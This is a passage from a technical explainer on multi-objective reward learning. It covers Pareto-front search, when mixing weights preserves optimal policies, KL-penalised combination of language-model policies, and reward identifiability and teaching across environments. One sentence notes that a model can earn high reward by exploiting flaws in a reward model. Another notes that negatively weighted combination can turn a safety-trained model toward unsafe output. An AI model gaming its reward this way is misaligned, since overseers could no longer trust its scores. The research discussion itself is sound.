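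With three or more objectives, the vertices are not enough to reconstruct the front. Li and colleagues give an example with four states, three actions and three objectives in which a Pareto-optimal vertex lies on a Pareto-optimal edge but on no Pareto-optimal two-dimensional face. But an agent with linear rewards needs only the vertices, because for any weights, at least one vertex is optimal. If W is smaller than the set of all positive weightings, a designer can replace the features with the rewards at the corners of W. Positive weights on these new objectives then correspond to mixtures of the corners.

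The method requires a finite, discounted problem with known transition probabilities, and every state must have a positive probability of being the starting state. Even then, neighbouring vertices only "almost surely" differ in one state, meaning that exceptions would have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities were drawn from a continuous distribution. Hand-designed problems can easily be exceptions. For example, if Alice books two trips, choosing from the same four flights for each, she switches both bookings from A to B at p = 0.8. The neighbouring vertices then differ in two choices, and the mixed booking lies halfway along the edge between them.

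Li and colleagues tested the search on problems with five or eight states. With three objectives and five to seven actions, it found every face of the front and took far less time than a method that evaluates all the deterministic policies. The eight-state problems have 390,625 such policies with five actions and 5,764,801 with seven. With four objectives, the search also found the vertices faster than optimistic linear support, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem.

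These results may not carry over to larger problems. Optimistic linear support solves a new decision problem for each policy it finds, whereas the neighbour search evaluates |S|(|A| − 1) policies for each vertex, or 300 with 100 states and 4 actions. If solving a problem takes less time than 300 evaluations, the neighbour search could be slower, unless the coverage set is so large that optimistic linear support spends most of its time keeping track of the kinks.

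Luo and Pappas extend the approach to long-run average costs, again assuming a single recurring group of states. They prove that policies at neighbouring vertices of the polytope of visit frequencies differ in exactly one state, and show how to reach any point on the edge between them by randomising only in that state. For example, if policy 1 spends half its time in that state and policy 2 spends a quarter, the agent gets the average of their costs by choosing policy 1's action there with probability 2/3. After policy 1's action, the agent takes two steps on average to return to the state, compared with four after policy 2's, so this probability gives the two policies equal time.

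Luo and Pappas also claim that when two neighbouring vertices are both Pareto optimal, so is every point between them. The flights are a counterexample. If Alice books the same trip every month, the problem has one state, so any two flights count as neighbours. A and D are both Pareto optimal, but choosing between them with a fair coin takes as long on average as booking B and costs more. The claim is true if both policies are optimal under a single weighting whose weights are all positive. The face test by Li and colleagues checks for such a weighting.

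Some problems have structure that makes the search much easier. Luo and Pappas consider a sensor that sends readings to a distant receiver, where each transmission uses energy and may fail. The designer wants to minimise the receiver's average error plus λ times the rate of transmission. If errors don't grow too fast between successful transmissions, the best policy is to transmit whenever the time since the last update reaches some threshold. A sensor that distinguishes 30 waiting times has more than a billion deterministic policies but only 31 threshold policies, including never transmitting. The search can move from each threshold to the next without solving any decision problem.

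In the paper's numerical example, where 30% of transmissions arrive, a single threshold is optimal for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1. Solving the problem separately for each whole number in that interval would give the same policy 70 times.

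## Which assumptions the argument needs

The flights, the maze and the sensor all have finitely many states and returns that are linear in the weights. The corner theorem needs much less. Let J₁, …, Jₘ be any objectives that each give every policy a score. If π scores highest on all of them, the same term-by-term comparison shows that it also scores highest on every mixture λ₁J₁ + … + λₘJₘ.

States don't appear in this argument, so there can be infinitely many. Policies can be non-stationary, meaning they can depend on the time or past events as well as the current state. The set of policies doesn't have to be convex either. An assistant that can book only flights A, B and D, and cannot randomise, should still book B for every p from 0.45 to 0.75.

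The objectives can also be nonlinear in the outcomes. For example, J₁ could be minus the variance of Alice's arrival time, and J₂ could be minus the highest price she might have to pay. A booking rule that is best on both is also best for every mixture of the two.

Some of the other results do need the stronger assumptions. For instance, if an agent can choose from infinitely many actions, the achievable feature expectations may form a disc instead of a polytope. Each direction of the weight vector then has its own optimum, so a coverage set for all weightings needs infinitely many policies.

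The corner theorem requires linear mixing, meaning that the objective at a mixture of corners must equal the same mixture of the objectives at those corners. This condition is easy to break without noticing.

### Rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters

Suppose option A gives a reward of θ² and option B gives a reward of 0.5, where θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. A is better at θ = −1 and θ = 1, where its reward is 1. B is better at θ = 0, where A's reward is 0. The interval of parameters is convex, but A's reward at θ = 0 is not the average of its rewards at −1 and 1.

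The same problem affects reward models, which are neural networks that score an agent's behaviour. A designer with two trained networks might treat every mixture of their parameters as a plausible reward. For example, suppose the first network receives a number x and has two hidden units, max(0, 3x) and max(0, x). Its output is the first unit minus twice the second, so for positive x the reward is 3x − 2x = x. The second network has the same units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it computes the same reward. Averaging the parameters makes both hidden units max(0, 2x) and both output weights −0.5, so the reward becomes −2x. An agent that makes x as large as possible is optimal for both networks but does as badly as possible under their average.

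The designer should therefore mix the networks' scores instead of their parameters. The two are equivalent if the networks share every layer except a linear last one. The outputs of the shared layers are then the features, and the parameters of the last layer are the weights.

The theorem can still hold when the reward is nonlinear. For example, option B's lead over option A is 0.5 − θ², so if θ lies between −0.7 and 0.7, B leads by 0.01 at each end and by more everywhere in between. In general, it is enough that a policy's lead over each alternative is a concave function of the parameters, because the value of a concave function at a mixture of points is at least the same mixture of its values at those points. B's lead is concave, but A's is convex, so this condition doesn't cover A.

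### Utilities applied after the weighting

A risk-averse person may prefer a modest sure gain to a gamble with a higher average. A common way to model this is to apply a concave function, such as a square root, to the total before taking the expectation. Compare an option that always gives the features (0.3, 0.3) with a fair lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1), when the agent maximises the expected value of √(w·outcome):

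| Weights | Sure option | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.548 | 0.5 |
| (½, ½) | 0.548 | 0.707 |
| (0, 1) | 0.548 | 0.5 |

The sure option is better at both corners but worse at the midpoint. At each corner, the lottery gives a weighted total of 1 or 0, and risk aversion lowers its value. At the midpoint, both of the lottery's outcomes give 0.5, so it carries no risk.

The order of the operations matters. If we take the square root of each feature before applying the weights, the objective is w₁E[√x₁] + w₂E[√x₂], which is linear in w. The lottery is then worth 0.5 for all weights that sum to 1, and the sure option is always better. If we instead take the expectation first and the square root last, the objective is √(w·μ(π)). Because the square root is increasing, this objective ranks policies in the same order as w·μ(π), so the theorem still holds. The lottery is now worth 0.707 and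 is better for all of these weights.

In the multi-objective literature, the expected scalarised returns criterion is the expectation of the utility, and the scalarised expected returns criterion is the utility of the expectation. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, recommends the first when a single outcome matters, as for a patient who can choose a treatment only once. The second suits a commuter who cares about average travel time over many trips. The two criteria agree when the utility is linear.

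Under a nonlinear utility, the best policy can also be one that is not optimal for any weights. If an agent values each run by the smaller of its two returns, the best choice among (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which no weighting makes optimal. Randomising between the other two doesn't help, because one of the returns would still be zero in every run.

The corner theorem allows each Jᵢ to be a nonlinear utility, but an optimal policy may then be harder to find or may not exist. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent collects (1, 0) at the first step and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). Its utility is minus the larger of its two distances from the target (3.5, 20), one for each feature, with the second divided by 19. From the start, the possible totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with utilities of −0.5 and −1, so the agent should plan to take (2, 20). From the second state,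 the totals are (2, 20) and (3, 1), with utilities of −1.5 and −1, so it should take (3, 1). No deterministic policy is therefore best from both states. Rodriguez-Soto proves that even if a utility is smooth and increases with every objective, there may be no policy, deterministic or randomised, that is optimal from every state.

If the utility is discontinuous, there may be no optimal policy, even from a single state. Suppose one action gives (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and the agent values expected totals of (x, y) at 2x + y, plus 1 if y is above zero. Taking the first action with probability k is worth 2 + k when k is less than 1, but only 2 when k = 1. Every policy can therefore be improved on, so there is no optimal policy for the corner theorem to apply to.

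### Averaging the transition probabilities

So far, only the reward has been uncertain, but the designer may also be unsure how the environment works. Suppose a path has two steps and pays 1 if both succeed. In one model the steps succeed with probabilities 1 and 0, and in another with probabilities 0 and 1. The path always fails in both models, so an agent should prefer a sure payment of 0.1. But if we average the two models, each step succeeds with probability 0.5, so the path has an expected payment of 0.25 and appears better than the sure payment.

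The return contains the product of the two probabilities, and a product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. If the models disagreed about only one step, the return would be linear in that step's probability and the theorem would hold. In longer problems, a policy's return can depend on products of many transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that the return is linear in the rewards, but that calculating it from the transition probabilities involves inverting a matrix, which is a nonlinear operation.

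The argument can fail even within one step if rewards and transitions are mixed together. In an example from Grand-Clément, an action in one model leaves the agent where it is and pays nothing, while in another it moves the agent to a new state and pays 1 for the move. In the halfway model, the agent moves with probability ½ and the move pays ½, so the expected reward is ¼ rather than ½, the average of the two models' rewards. Suppose an alternative action pays −0.1 in the first model and 0.9 in the second. This action is worse by 0.1 in both models, but in the halfway model it pays 0.4 and is better by 0.15.

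Linearity holds again if chance selects one model at the start and that model applies throughout, as in Critch and Russell's coin flip. The path then fails whichever model is selected, so the sure 0.1 remains the better choice. In this case, the corner theorem applies even to policies that respond to everything the agent has seen.

Such policies become valuable when no policy is optimal in every model. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state that pays 1 and the other to a bad state that pays nothing, and both states lead back to the start. Two models disagree about which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin at every choice expects to earn 2.37 in either model. If it tosses a coin only for the first choice, it can see where that action leads and choose correctly from then on, so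 it expects to earn 4.29. An agent that knew the model from the start would earn 4.74. In the averaged model, there is nothing to learn, and every policy has an expected return of 2.37.

Uncertain transitions also make it harder to compute the lowest return a policy might get. If the possible rewards form a polytope, a linear program gives the lowest return of a fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves that the same task can be NP-hard for a convex set of transition models, so probably no efficient method always works. In the proof, a traveller moves at random along one-way roads between n towns and earns 1 at each visit to the home town. The possible models are those in which, for each town, the probabilities of the moves out of it sum to 1 and so do the probabilities of the moves into it. The return is lowest when the traveller stays away from home as long as possible. It can fall to 1/(1 − γⁿ)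 exactly when some round trip passes through every town once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard.

A similar difficulty arises when an agent can observe its rewards as when it can learn about its environment. Grand-Clément's policies respond to past states and actions but not to past rewards, so they behave the same way whatever the rewards are. Suppose instead that Alice's assistant learns p before booking, and books A if p is 0.9 and D otherwise. This rule is optimal at both ends of the range from 0.1 to 0.9. But at p = 0.5 it books D at a cost of 5, when B would cost 3.5. The rule's feature expectations change with p, so its cost is not linear in p.

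### Training with a penalty for change

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Given a prompt x, the model produces a response y, which earns a reward r(x, y). Write π₀ for the reference model. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. Another common method rewards the agent for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. This is the same penalty, apart from a constant, with a reference policy that chooses uniformly at random.

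The penalty is nonlinear in the policy but doesn't depend on the reward. If we mix the rewards with λs that sum to 1, the objectives mix in the same way, so the corner theorem still holds. The approximate version holds too, because regret is still a convex function of the weights. But doubling all the weights now changes the optimal policy, because the reward doubles while the penalty stays the same. The set of weights for which a policy is optimal is still convex but no longer a cone.

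The optimal policy has an explicit formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this policy is optimal, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. This gives

J(π) = E[β log Z(x)] − β E[KL(π ‖ π*)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π and π* agree on every prompt that can occur, and negative otherwise. So π* is the only optimal policy, and every other policy's regret is β times its average divergence from π*. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this identity to bound the error in combining trained models.

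The optimum is also unique when the agent acts over many steps. If V(s) is the optimal value from state s, including future penalties, then

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

When we add up the discounted rewards and penalties over a run, all the V terms cancel except the one for the starting state. The total is that V minus β times the sum of the discounted divergences between π and π* in the states π visits. An optimal policy must therefore agree with π* in every state it visits.

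Uniqueness strengthens the link between feature expectations and behaviour. Without a penalty, two policies can have the same feature expectations and behave differently, like the two roads home with the same toll and driving time. With a penalty, this cannot happen if both policies are optimal for some weights. Suppose π₁ is optimal at w₁, π₂ is optimal at w₂, and both have feature expectations μ. Write Ω(π) for a policy's expected total divergence from the reference. Since π₁ is optimal at w₁,

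w₁·μ − βΩ(π₁) ≥ w₁·μ − βΩ(π₂),

so Ω(π₁) is at most Ω(π₂). The same argument at w₂ shows that Ω(π₂) is at most Ω(π₁), so the two are equal. Therefore π₂ does as well as π₁ at w₁ and is also optimal there. Only one policy is optimal at w₁, so π₁ and π₂ are the same policy, apart from choices in states that they never reach.

However, two rewards seldom share an optimal policy under this kind of training. In the one-step case, suppose that π* is optimal for both r₁ and r₂. Dividing one formula for π* by the other gives

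r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = β log(Z₁(x)/Z₂(x)).

The right side doesn't depend on the response, so the two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant never changes the optimal policy, because it cancels when we divide by Z(x). The rewards therefore share an optimal policy only in the trivial case where they agree on the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt. With several steps, the rewards can also differ by a potential-based term, because subtracting one formula for r(s, a) from the other leaves h(s) − γE[h(s′)], where h is the difference between the two value functions.

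Suppose Alice's assistant chooses among the four flights with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each flight with equal probability. The optimal policies at three weights are:

| Flight | p = 0.45 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2% | 21.1% | 41.0% |
| B | 41.3% | 57.4% | 52.7% |
| C | 35.5% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| D | 16.0% | 4.3% | 0.8% |

Booking B is optimal at all three without the penalty, and it is still the most likely flight at each with the penalty, but the probabilities then differ. A single policy can still do fairly well across the range. The policy for p = 0.6 has a regret of 0.235 at p = 0.45 and 0.179 at p = 0.75, so its regret is at most 0.235 between them. Reducing β makes the policies more similar. With β = 0.1, the probability of booking B is 82% at one end of the range and 92% at the other.

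### Combining the corner policies

The formula for the optimal policy also makes it possible to find the policy for a mixture from the corner policies alone. Let πᵢ be the optimal policy for reward rᵢ. Each rᵢ equals β log(πᵢ/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. If we substitute these expressions into the formula for the mixture λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ, the constants disappear into Z and the powers of π₀ cancel, which leaves

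π(y | x) = π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × πₘ(y | x)^λₘ / N(x),

where N(x) is again the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy for the mixture is thus a weighted geometric mean of the corner policies, rescaled to add up to 1. All the corner policies must have the same reference model and the same β.

The middle column of the flight table is the geometric mean of the outer two. It gives B a higher probability (57.4%) than a coin toss between the two outer policies would (47%), because B is the only flight with a high probability under both. If one response is the most likely under every corner policy, it is also the most likely under every mixture, because its probability relative to any other response is a product of ratios that are all at least 1.

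N also measures how much value the agent loses by not knowing which corner applies. For the test at a single weighting, the average optimal value at the corners exceeds the optimal value at the mixture by −β log N(x), averaged over prompts. This gap is zero only if all the corner policies are the same. For the flights, N is 0.813 and the gap is 0.207, but without the penalty the gap is zero.

Unlike the corner theorem, this derivation uses only equations, so some of the λs can be negative as long as they sum to 1. For example, combining the policy for p = 0.75 raised to the power 1.5 with the policy for p = 0.45 raised to the power −0.5 gives the exact policy for p = 0.9.

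Without a penalty, the corner policies don't contain enough information to find the optimal policy for a mixture of rewards. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give an example with two rewards and four responses. The first response earns 1 and −1, the second earns −1 and 1, one of the other two earns ½ from both rewards, and the last earns 0 from both. One corner policy always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, so we can't tell from them which of the remaining responses earns ½, though that one is optimal for an equal mixture. A KL penalty avoids this problem because we can calculate a response's reward, up to a constant for the prompt, from its probability relative to the reference model. Some other penalties, including total variation and chi-squared distance, don't work because the optimal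 policy can give a response zero probability, and then we can't recover its exact reward.

Real training finds the corner policies only approximately. Suppose each trained policy's log-probability for every response is within L of the correct value. The weighted average of the log-probabilities is then off by at most L, and so is log N, so the combined log-probabilities are off by at most 2L and the regret is at most 2βL. Shi and colleagues prove a bound of 2e^C·L, where C limits how far the corner policies are from the reference model. This is looser than 2βL whenever β is below 1. Both bounds rest on a strong assumption, because L has to cover every possible response, however rare.

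Language models also produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In practice, developers take the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale it, and repeat. This is not the same as taking the geometric mean over whole responses. Suppose two models each begin with "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", both always finish in the same way. After "b", one model writes "c" with probability 0.9 and "d" with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the geometric mean over whole responses gives the response beginning with "a" a probability of 0.625. The token-by-token rule gives it 0.5, because the first-token probabilities don't reflect how the models differ after "b".

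### Tests on language models

Shi and colleagues named the token-by-token rule multi-objective decoding. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained three versions of it, one each to be helpful, harmless and humorous. With equal weights on the three objectives, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more reward overall than "rewarded soups", an earlier method that averages the parameters of the trained models. It also did better for every pair of objectives. Retraining a model on the weighted reward gave better results for harmlessness and humour, but it requires a new training run for each weighting.

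Averaging the parameters of policies has the same weakness as averaging the parameters of reward models. Shi and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, averaging may be unable to produce the best policy for a mixture. The two methods are equivalent when the models differ only in a linear last layer.

They also tried negative weights, using one model trained for general quality and another trained for safety. Changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 4 and −3 raised the helpfulness score from 7.28 to 8.68 and lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −13.78. A model trained to be safe can therefore help someone build an unsafe one. Rewarded soups produced meaningless text with weights of 5 and −4.

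Another test combined a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code with two 13-billion-parameter models trained for safety and general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of a set of coding problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33 to 44, although the best of the three models scored 49.5 alone. With equal weights, the combination solved only 22% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models. The coding model was trained on examples, not by maximising a reward with a penalty, so the formula gives no guarantee here.

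These experiments show that the rule is useful, but not that it finds the optimal policy for the mixture. The researchers mostly measured reward, and a model can earn a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They couldn't directly measure how far the combined model had moved from the reference.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing combined models with models trained on the mixed reward. Most of their models had 0.6 billion parameters. They trained one set on 20 simple measures of text, such as formality and sentence length, using two algorithms. GRPO scores several new responses to each prompt, while DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses. They trained two other sets on learned reward models using PPO.

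The table gives each method's median reward error and median divergence from the trained model, using the true mixing weights. Reward error is 0 if the method matches the trained model's gain over the reference model, and 1 if its reward is no better than the reference model's. Divergence is expressed as a fraction of the reference model's divergence from the trained model. The "best-weighted model" is the single model whose reward has the most weight.

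| Training | Mixtures tested | Reward error, combined | Reward error, best-weighted model | Relative divergence, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text measures, GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Text measures, DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Four reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

For comparison, repeating the training on the mixed reward with a different random seed gave errors of 0.12 with GRPO and 0.17 with DPO. The formula therefore predicts the reward fairly well, though using a single model is sometimes about as good or better. Matching the reward doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. With DPO, the combined model was closer to the trained model than the reference was for only 13 of the 32 mixtures.

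Part of the error arises because GRPO and DPO don't mix objectives linearly. GRPO rescales the scores of each prompt's responses so that their standard deviation is 1, and DPO uses only the order of the responses in each pair. If two uncorrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, which GRPO scales back up to 1. Training on the average therefore moves the model further from the reference than the formula predicts. Hamidieh and colleagues compensate by strengthening the combined change, in this case by a factor of about 1.41. The GRPO and DPO results in the table include this correction. PPO keeps the reward's scale, and its results needed no correction.

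The token-by-token rule mattered less. For three GRPO mixtures, reweighting sampled responses to imitate the geometric mean over whole responses hardly changed the average reward, and it moved the result further from the trained model in all six settings tested. The formula describes perfectly trained models, so following it more exactly doesn't necessarily bring imperfect ones closer to each other.

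Hamidieh and colleagues also predicted the results of training on rewards that were not mixtures of the others. They left out each of the 20 text measures in turn and combined the remaining models to approximate the model trained on it. Before generating text with the combination, they checked how well the changes in the other models' log-probabilities predicted the missing reward on sample responses. With GRPO, the combined models achieved a median of 55% of the trained model's gain when the changes predicted the reward well, and 22% otherwise. The check can miss a rare response that exploits a flaw in the new reward, because the sample may not include it.

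## Why the answer changes with the environment

Suppose Alice's weight on price, p, is between 0.45 and 0.75, so that B is the best of the four flights for every weight in that range. The airline then adds flight H, which costs $3 and takes 3 hours. H has a weighted cost of 3p + 3(1 − p) = 3 for every p, while B's is 5 − 3p. H is therefore best when p is below 2/3, and B is best when p is above it. Alice's weight set has not changed, but no single policy is now optimal for all of it. If her assistant keeps booking B, she can lose up to 0.65, at p = 0.45.

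The answer changes because every achievable policy adds an inequality to B's optimality region. Adding H narrows that region from 3/7 ≤ p ≤ 0.8 to 2/3 ≤ p ≤ 0.8. It also leaves flight C optimal only at p = 0.25, where C ties with H and D, because C's features, (6, 2), are halfway between H's (3, 3) and D's (9, 1).

Adding a policy can only shrink the regions where the existing policies are optimal, and removing one can only enlarge the regions of those that remain. But removing a policy can leave a weight set without a common optimal policy. For example, if B sells out and H doesn't exist, C is best for p from 0.45 to 7/12 and A is best from 7/12 to 0.75.

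The answer can change even if the list of flights stays the same. Suppose B includes a connection, and passengers now have a 10% chance of missing it and arriving four hours late. B's expected duration rises to 5.4 hours and its cost to 5.4 − 3.4p. At p = 0.45, B's cost is 3.87 and C's is 3.8, so C is better.

A common optimal policy is guaranteed to carry over to a new environment if its feature expectations stay the same and no new feature expectations become achievable, because every alternative was already available in the old environment. Without a condition like this, any weight set that contains two different trade-offs can lose its common optimal policy. Let w₁ and w₂ be weight vectors of length 1 that point in different directions, and let an environment offer two options whose features differ by w₁ − w₂. One option scores higher by 1 − w₁·w₂ under w₁ and lower by the same amount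 under w₂, so neither is optimal for both. For instance, Alice would pay about $1.22 to save an hour at p = 0.45, but only about 33 cents at p = 0.75. If one flight costs a dollar more than another and is an hour shorter, she would choose it at p = 0.45 but not at p = 0.75.

### Learning weights from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible reward set is the set of rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For a linear reward and an optimal demonstrator, it is the optimality region of the demonstrated policy. In the training environment, that policy is therefore optimal for every reward in the set, but the definition does not guarantee that these rewards share an optimal policy in other environments.

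Suppose an observer watches Alice choose among the original four flights, and she always books B. The observer can conclude that p is between 3/7 and 0.8, and more bookings of B would not narrow the range. Once H is on sale, H is best for weights in that range below 2/3, and B is best for those above. The test at a single weighting detects that no one flight is best across the range, because the lowest cost at the midpoint is 3, while the lowest costs at the ends are 3 and 2.6, with a mean of 2.8. Watching Alice choose in the new market would narrow the range to between 3/7 and 2/3 if she booked H, or between 2/3 and 0.8 if she booked B.

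Richer data from the old market can also narrow the range. If Alice ranked the flights B, A, C, D, her preference for A over C would raise the lower limit to 7/12, though the range would still include 2/3. Her choices are more informative if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses at random, with each flight's probability proportional to e raised to minus its cost. At p = 0.6, she books B 57.4% of the time and C 17.3% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, which equals the difference in cost, 7p − 3, so p is exactly 0.6.

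In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for people who compare pieces of behaviour. If the probability of a mistake falls in a known way as the difference in return grows, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Error-free comparisons determine less because they give only the order of the returns. The result depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge real people rarely fit perfectly.

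### Reward changes that leave the optimal policies alone

With only two features, the ambiguity is a range of p, but it is much larger when every transition can have its own reward. Skalse and colleagues describe it in terms of changes to the reward that an observer could not detect. Their rewards, r(s, a, s′), may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and action. The table lists four kinds of change that preserve the optimal policies in the training environment and shows whether each must still preserve them after the environment changes.

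| Change to the reward | After a change in transition probabilities | After a change in discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | Yes | Yes |
| Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state | Yes | No |
| Move reward between possible next states, keeping the expected reward of each action | No | Yes |
| Make any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | No | No |

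Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is the potential shaping described earlier. The added terms cancel within each path, so the path probabilities don't matter, but the γ in those terms must match the γ used to discount the total reward.

Shaping is less robust when the reward is a table of state-action pairs. Each entry contains the average of Φ(s′) under the old transition probabilities, which may be wrong in a new environment. For example, suppose road a leads to town X and road b leads to town Y, and the traveller stays forever in whichever town she reaches. Taking road b earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so b is better. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in X and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 for taking road a and −1 for every step spent in X. After discounting, the steps in X total −9, so road a still has a return of 0.

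If the roads' destinations are swapped, b is still better under the original reward, by 1 to 0. But under the shaped table, road a earns 9 and leads to Y, where there is no penalty, while road b earns 1 and leads to X, where the penalty brings its total to −8. Road a is therefore better under the shaped table, which is the wrong result. If the reward had depended on the town reached, the bonus of 9 would have moved to road b and the additions would still have cancelled.

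Moving reward between next states causes a different failure. Suppose an action leads to a dry road or a wet road with equal probability. A reward of 1 on either road has the same expectation as a reward of −9 on the dry road and 11 on the wet one. If the probability of a dry road rises to 0.9, the expectation of the constant reward is still 1, but the expectation of the other falls to −7. A method that uses only expected rewards in the old environment cannot distinguish the two.

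Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit. Whatever expected rewards we choose in the new environment for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces them and still matches the true reward in the old environment. The proof solves two linear equations for each such action, one for the old probabilities and one for the new. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are linearly independent. The result covers rewards learned from optimal behaviour and from the two standard models of noisy behaviour. It requires rewards that depend on the next state, because the expected value of a reward that depends only on the current state and action doesn't change with the transition probabilities.

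The last row of the table includes rewards that have little to do with the expert's purpose. One is the reward used earlier to single out a policy, which is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for any other. In a new environment, it rewards an agent for repeating the same actions wherever they lead.

### A stated reward as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to rewards that designers write down. Designers usually check a reward by looking at the behaviour it produces in a few situations they have in mind. Inverse reward design therefore treats the stated weights v as evidence about the true weights w, to be read in the light of that training environment. Let μ(v) be the feature expectations of the agent that optimises v there. The likelihood of stating v is

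P(v | w) = exp(β w·μ(v)) / Z(w),

where β measures how reliably the designer chooses well, and Z(w) adds up the numerator over all the weights the designer might have stated. Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a probability distribution over the true weights. As β grows, the distribution approaches the prior restricted to the optimality region of the policy that v produces. A perfectly reliable designer's reward is then no more informative than a demonstration of that policy.

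The main illustration is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designer plans for grass and dirt paths but forgets about lava. Since lava never appears in training, its entry in μ(v) is zero for every v. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), so if the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. When the test map contained lava, robots that followed the stated reward often drove through it, while robots that drew several weight vectors from the posterior and planned for the worst of them mostly went around it.

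The method offers no guarantee for the new map. The robot is cautious because its prior allows for lava being very bad and because of its rule for planning under uncertainty. The same prior and rule would steer it away from unfamiliar terrain that was harmless.

### Teaching in several environments

A teacher who knows the true weights can choose environments that expose the remaining ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that share features and true weights but differ in layout. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the agent partway through one. Each type of feedback, if error-free, gives one or more inequalities w·d ≥ 0, where d is the preferred trajectory's features minus the rejected one's.

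Their main theorem gives a condition under which no amount of feedback in one environment is enough. If some feature difference in environment 2 is not a linear combination of the differences available in environment 1, then some direction u is perpendicular to every difference in environment 1 but not to that one. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves every comparison in environment 1 unchanged, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a comparison in environment 2. In the simplest case, environment 1 has no lava, and u changes only the weight on lava.

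The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four flights' features differ in every direction of the price–hours plane, so no such u exists, yet even Alice's full ranking left p anywhere from 7/12 to 0.8. Larian and colleagues separately checked 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid and found that this milder ambiguity is common. Optimal demonstrations left a narrow wedge of possible weights in some layouts and a much wider one in others.

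The type of feedback also affects how large a region of reward weights remains. In a test on one small grid with 1 to 20 items of each type, demonstrations always left the smallest region, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. Comparisons did nearly as well at 15 to 20 items, whereas additional corrections and stops soon made little difference. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region, since they can also rank two bad trajectories against each other.

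To choose lessons, the teacher first lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could reveal. The algorithm, called HSCOT, then works in two stages:

1. Pick the environment that can reveal the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
2. Within those environments, pick the item of feedback that reveals the most uncovered inequalities, and repeat until the list is complete.

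Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 6 × 6 grids and on lava mazes. The mazes had four features, with true weights of −1 on distance to the goal, −8 on entering lava, −2 on being next to lava and −0.05 on each step. The researchers held out 10 of the 50 environments in each domain for testing and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The comparison method spread the same amount of feedback at random over the training environments.

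In the grids, the rewards learned through HSCOT led to no regret in the held-out environments with any type of feedback, while random teaching led to substantial regret. In the mazes, the average regret was close to zero and again lower than with random teaching. HSCOT also used fewer environments than random teaching. In the mazes, it used 5.5 on average instead of 7.1 when teaching by demonstrations, and 12 instead of 15 when teaching by stops. HSCOT did worst with stops, which left a mean regret of 0.188 in the one set of 50 mazes that the researchers map in detail, while the other three types of feedback left none.

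These are good results for new layouts that resemble the old ones. The method has no formal guarantee for an unseen environment, and Larian and colleagues assume that training and test environments come from the same distribution. But by Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, the lessons imply a new inequality w·d ≥ 0 exactly when d is a sum of non-negative multiples of the differences already taught. Flight B's advantage over D follows from its advantages over A and C, but its advantage over H does not. A maze with a new kind of hazard would fail this condition no matter how many old mazes the teacher used.

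### Picking one reward from the feasible set

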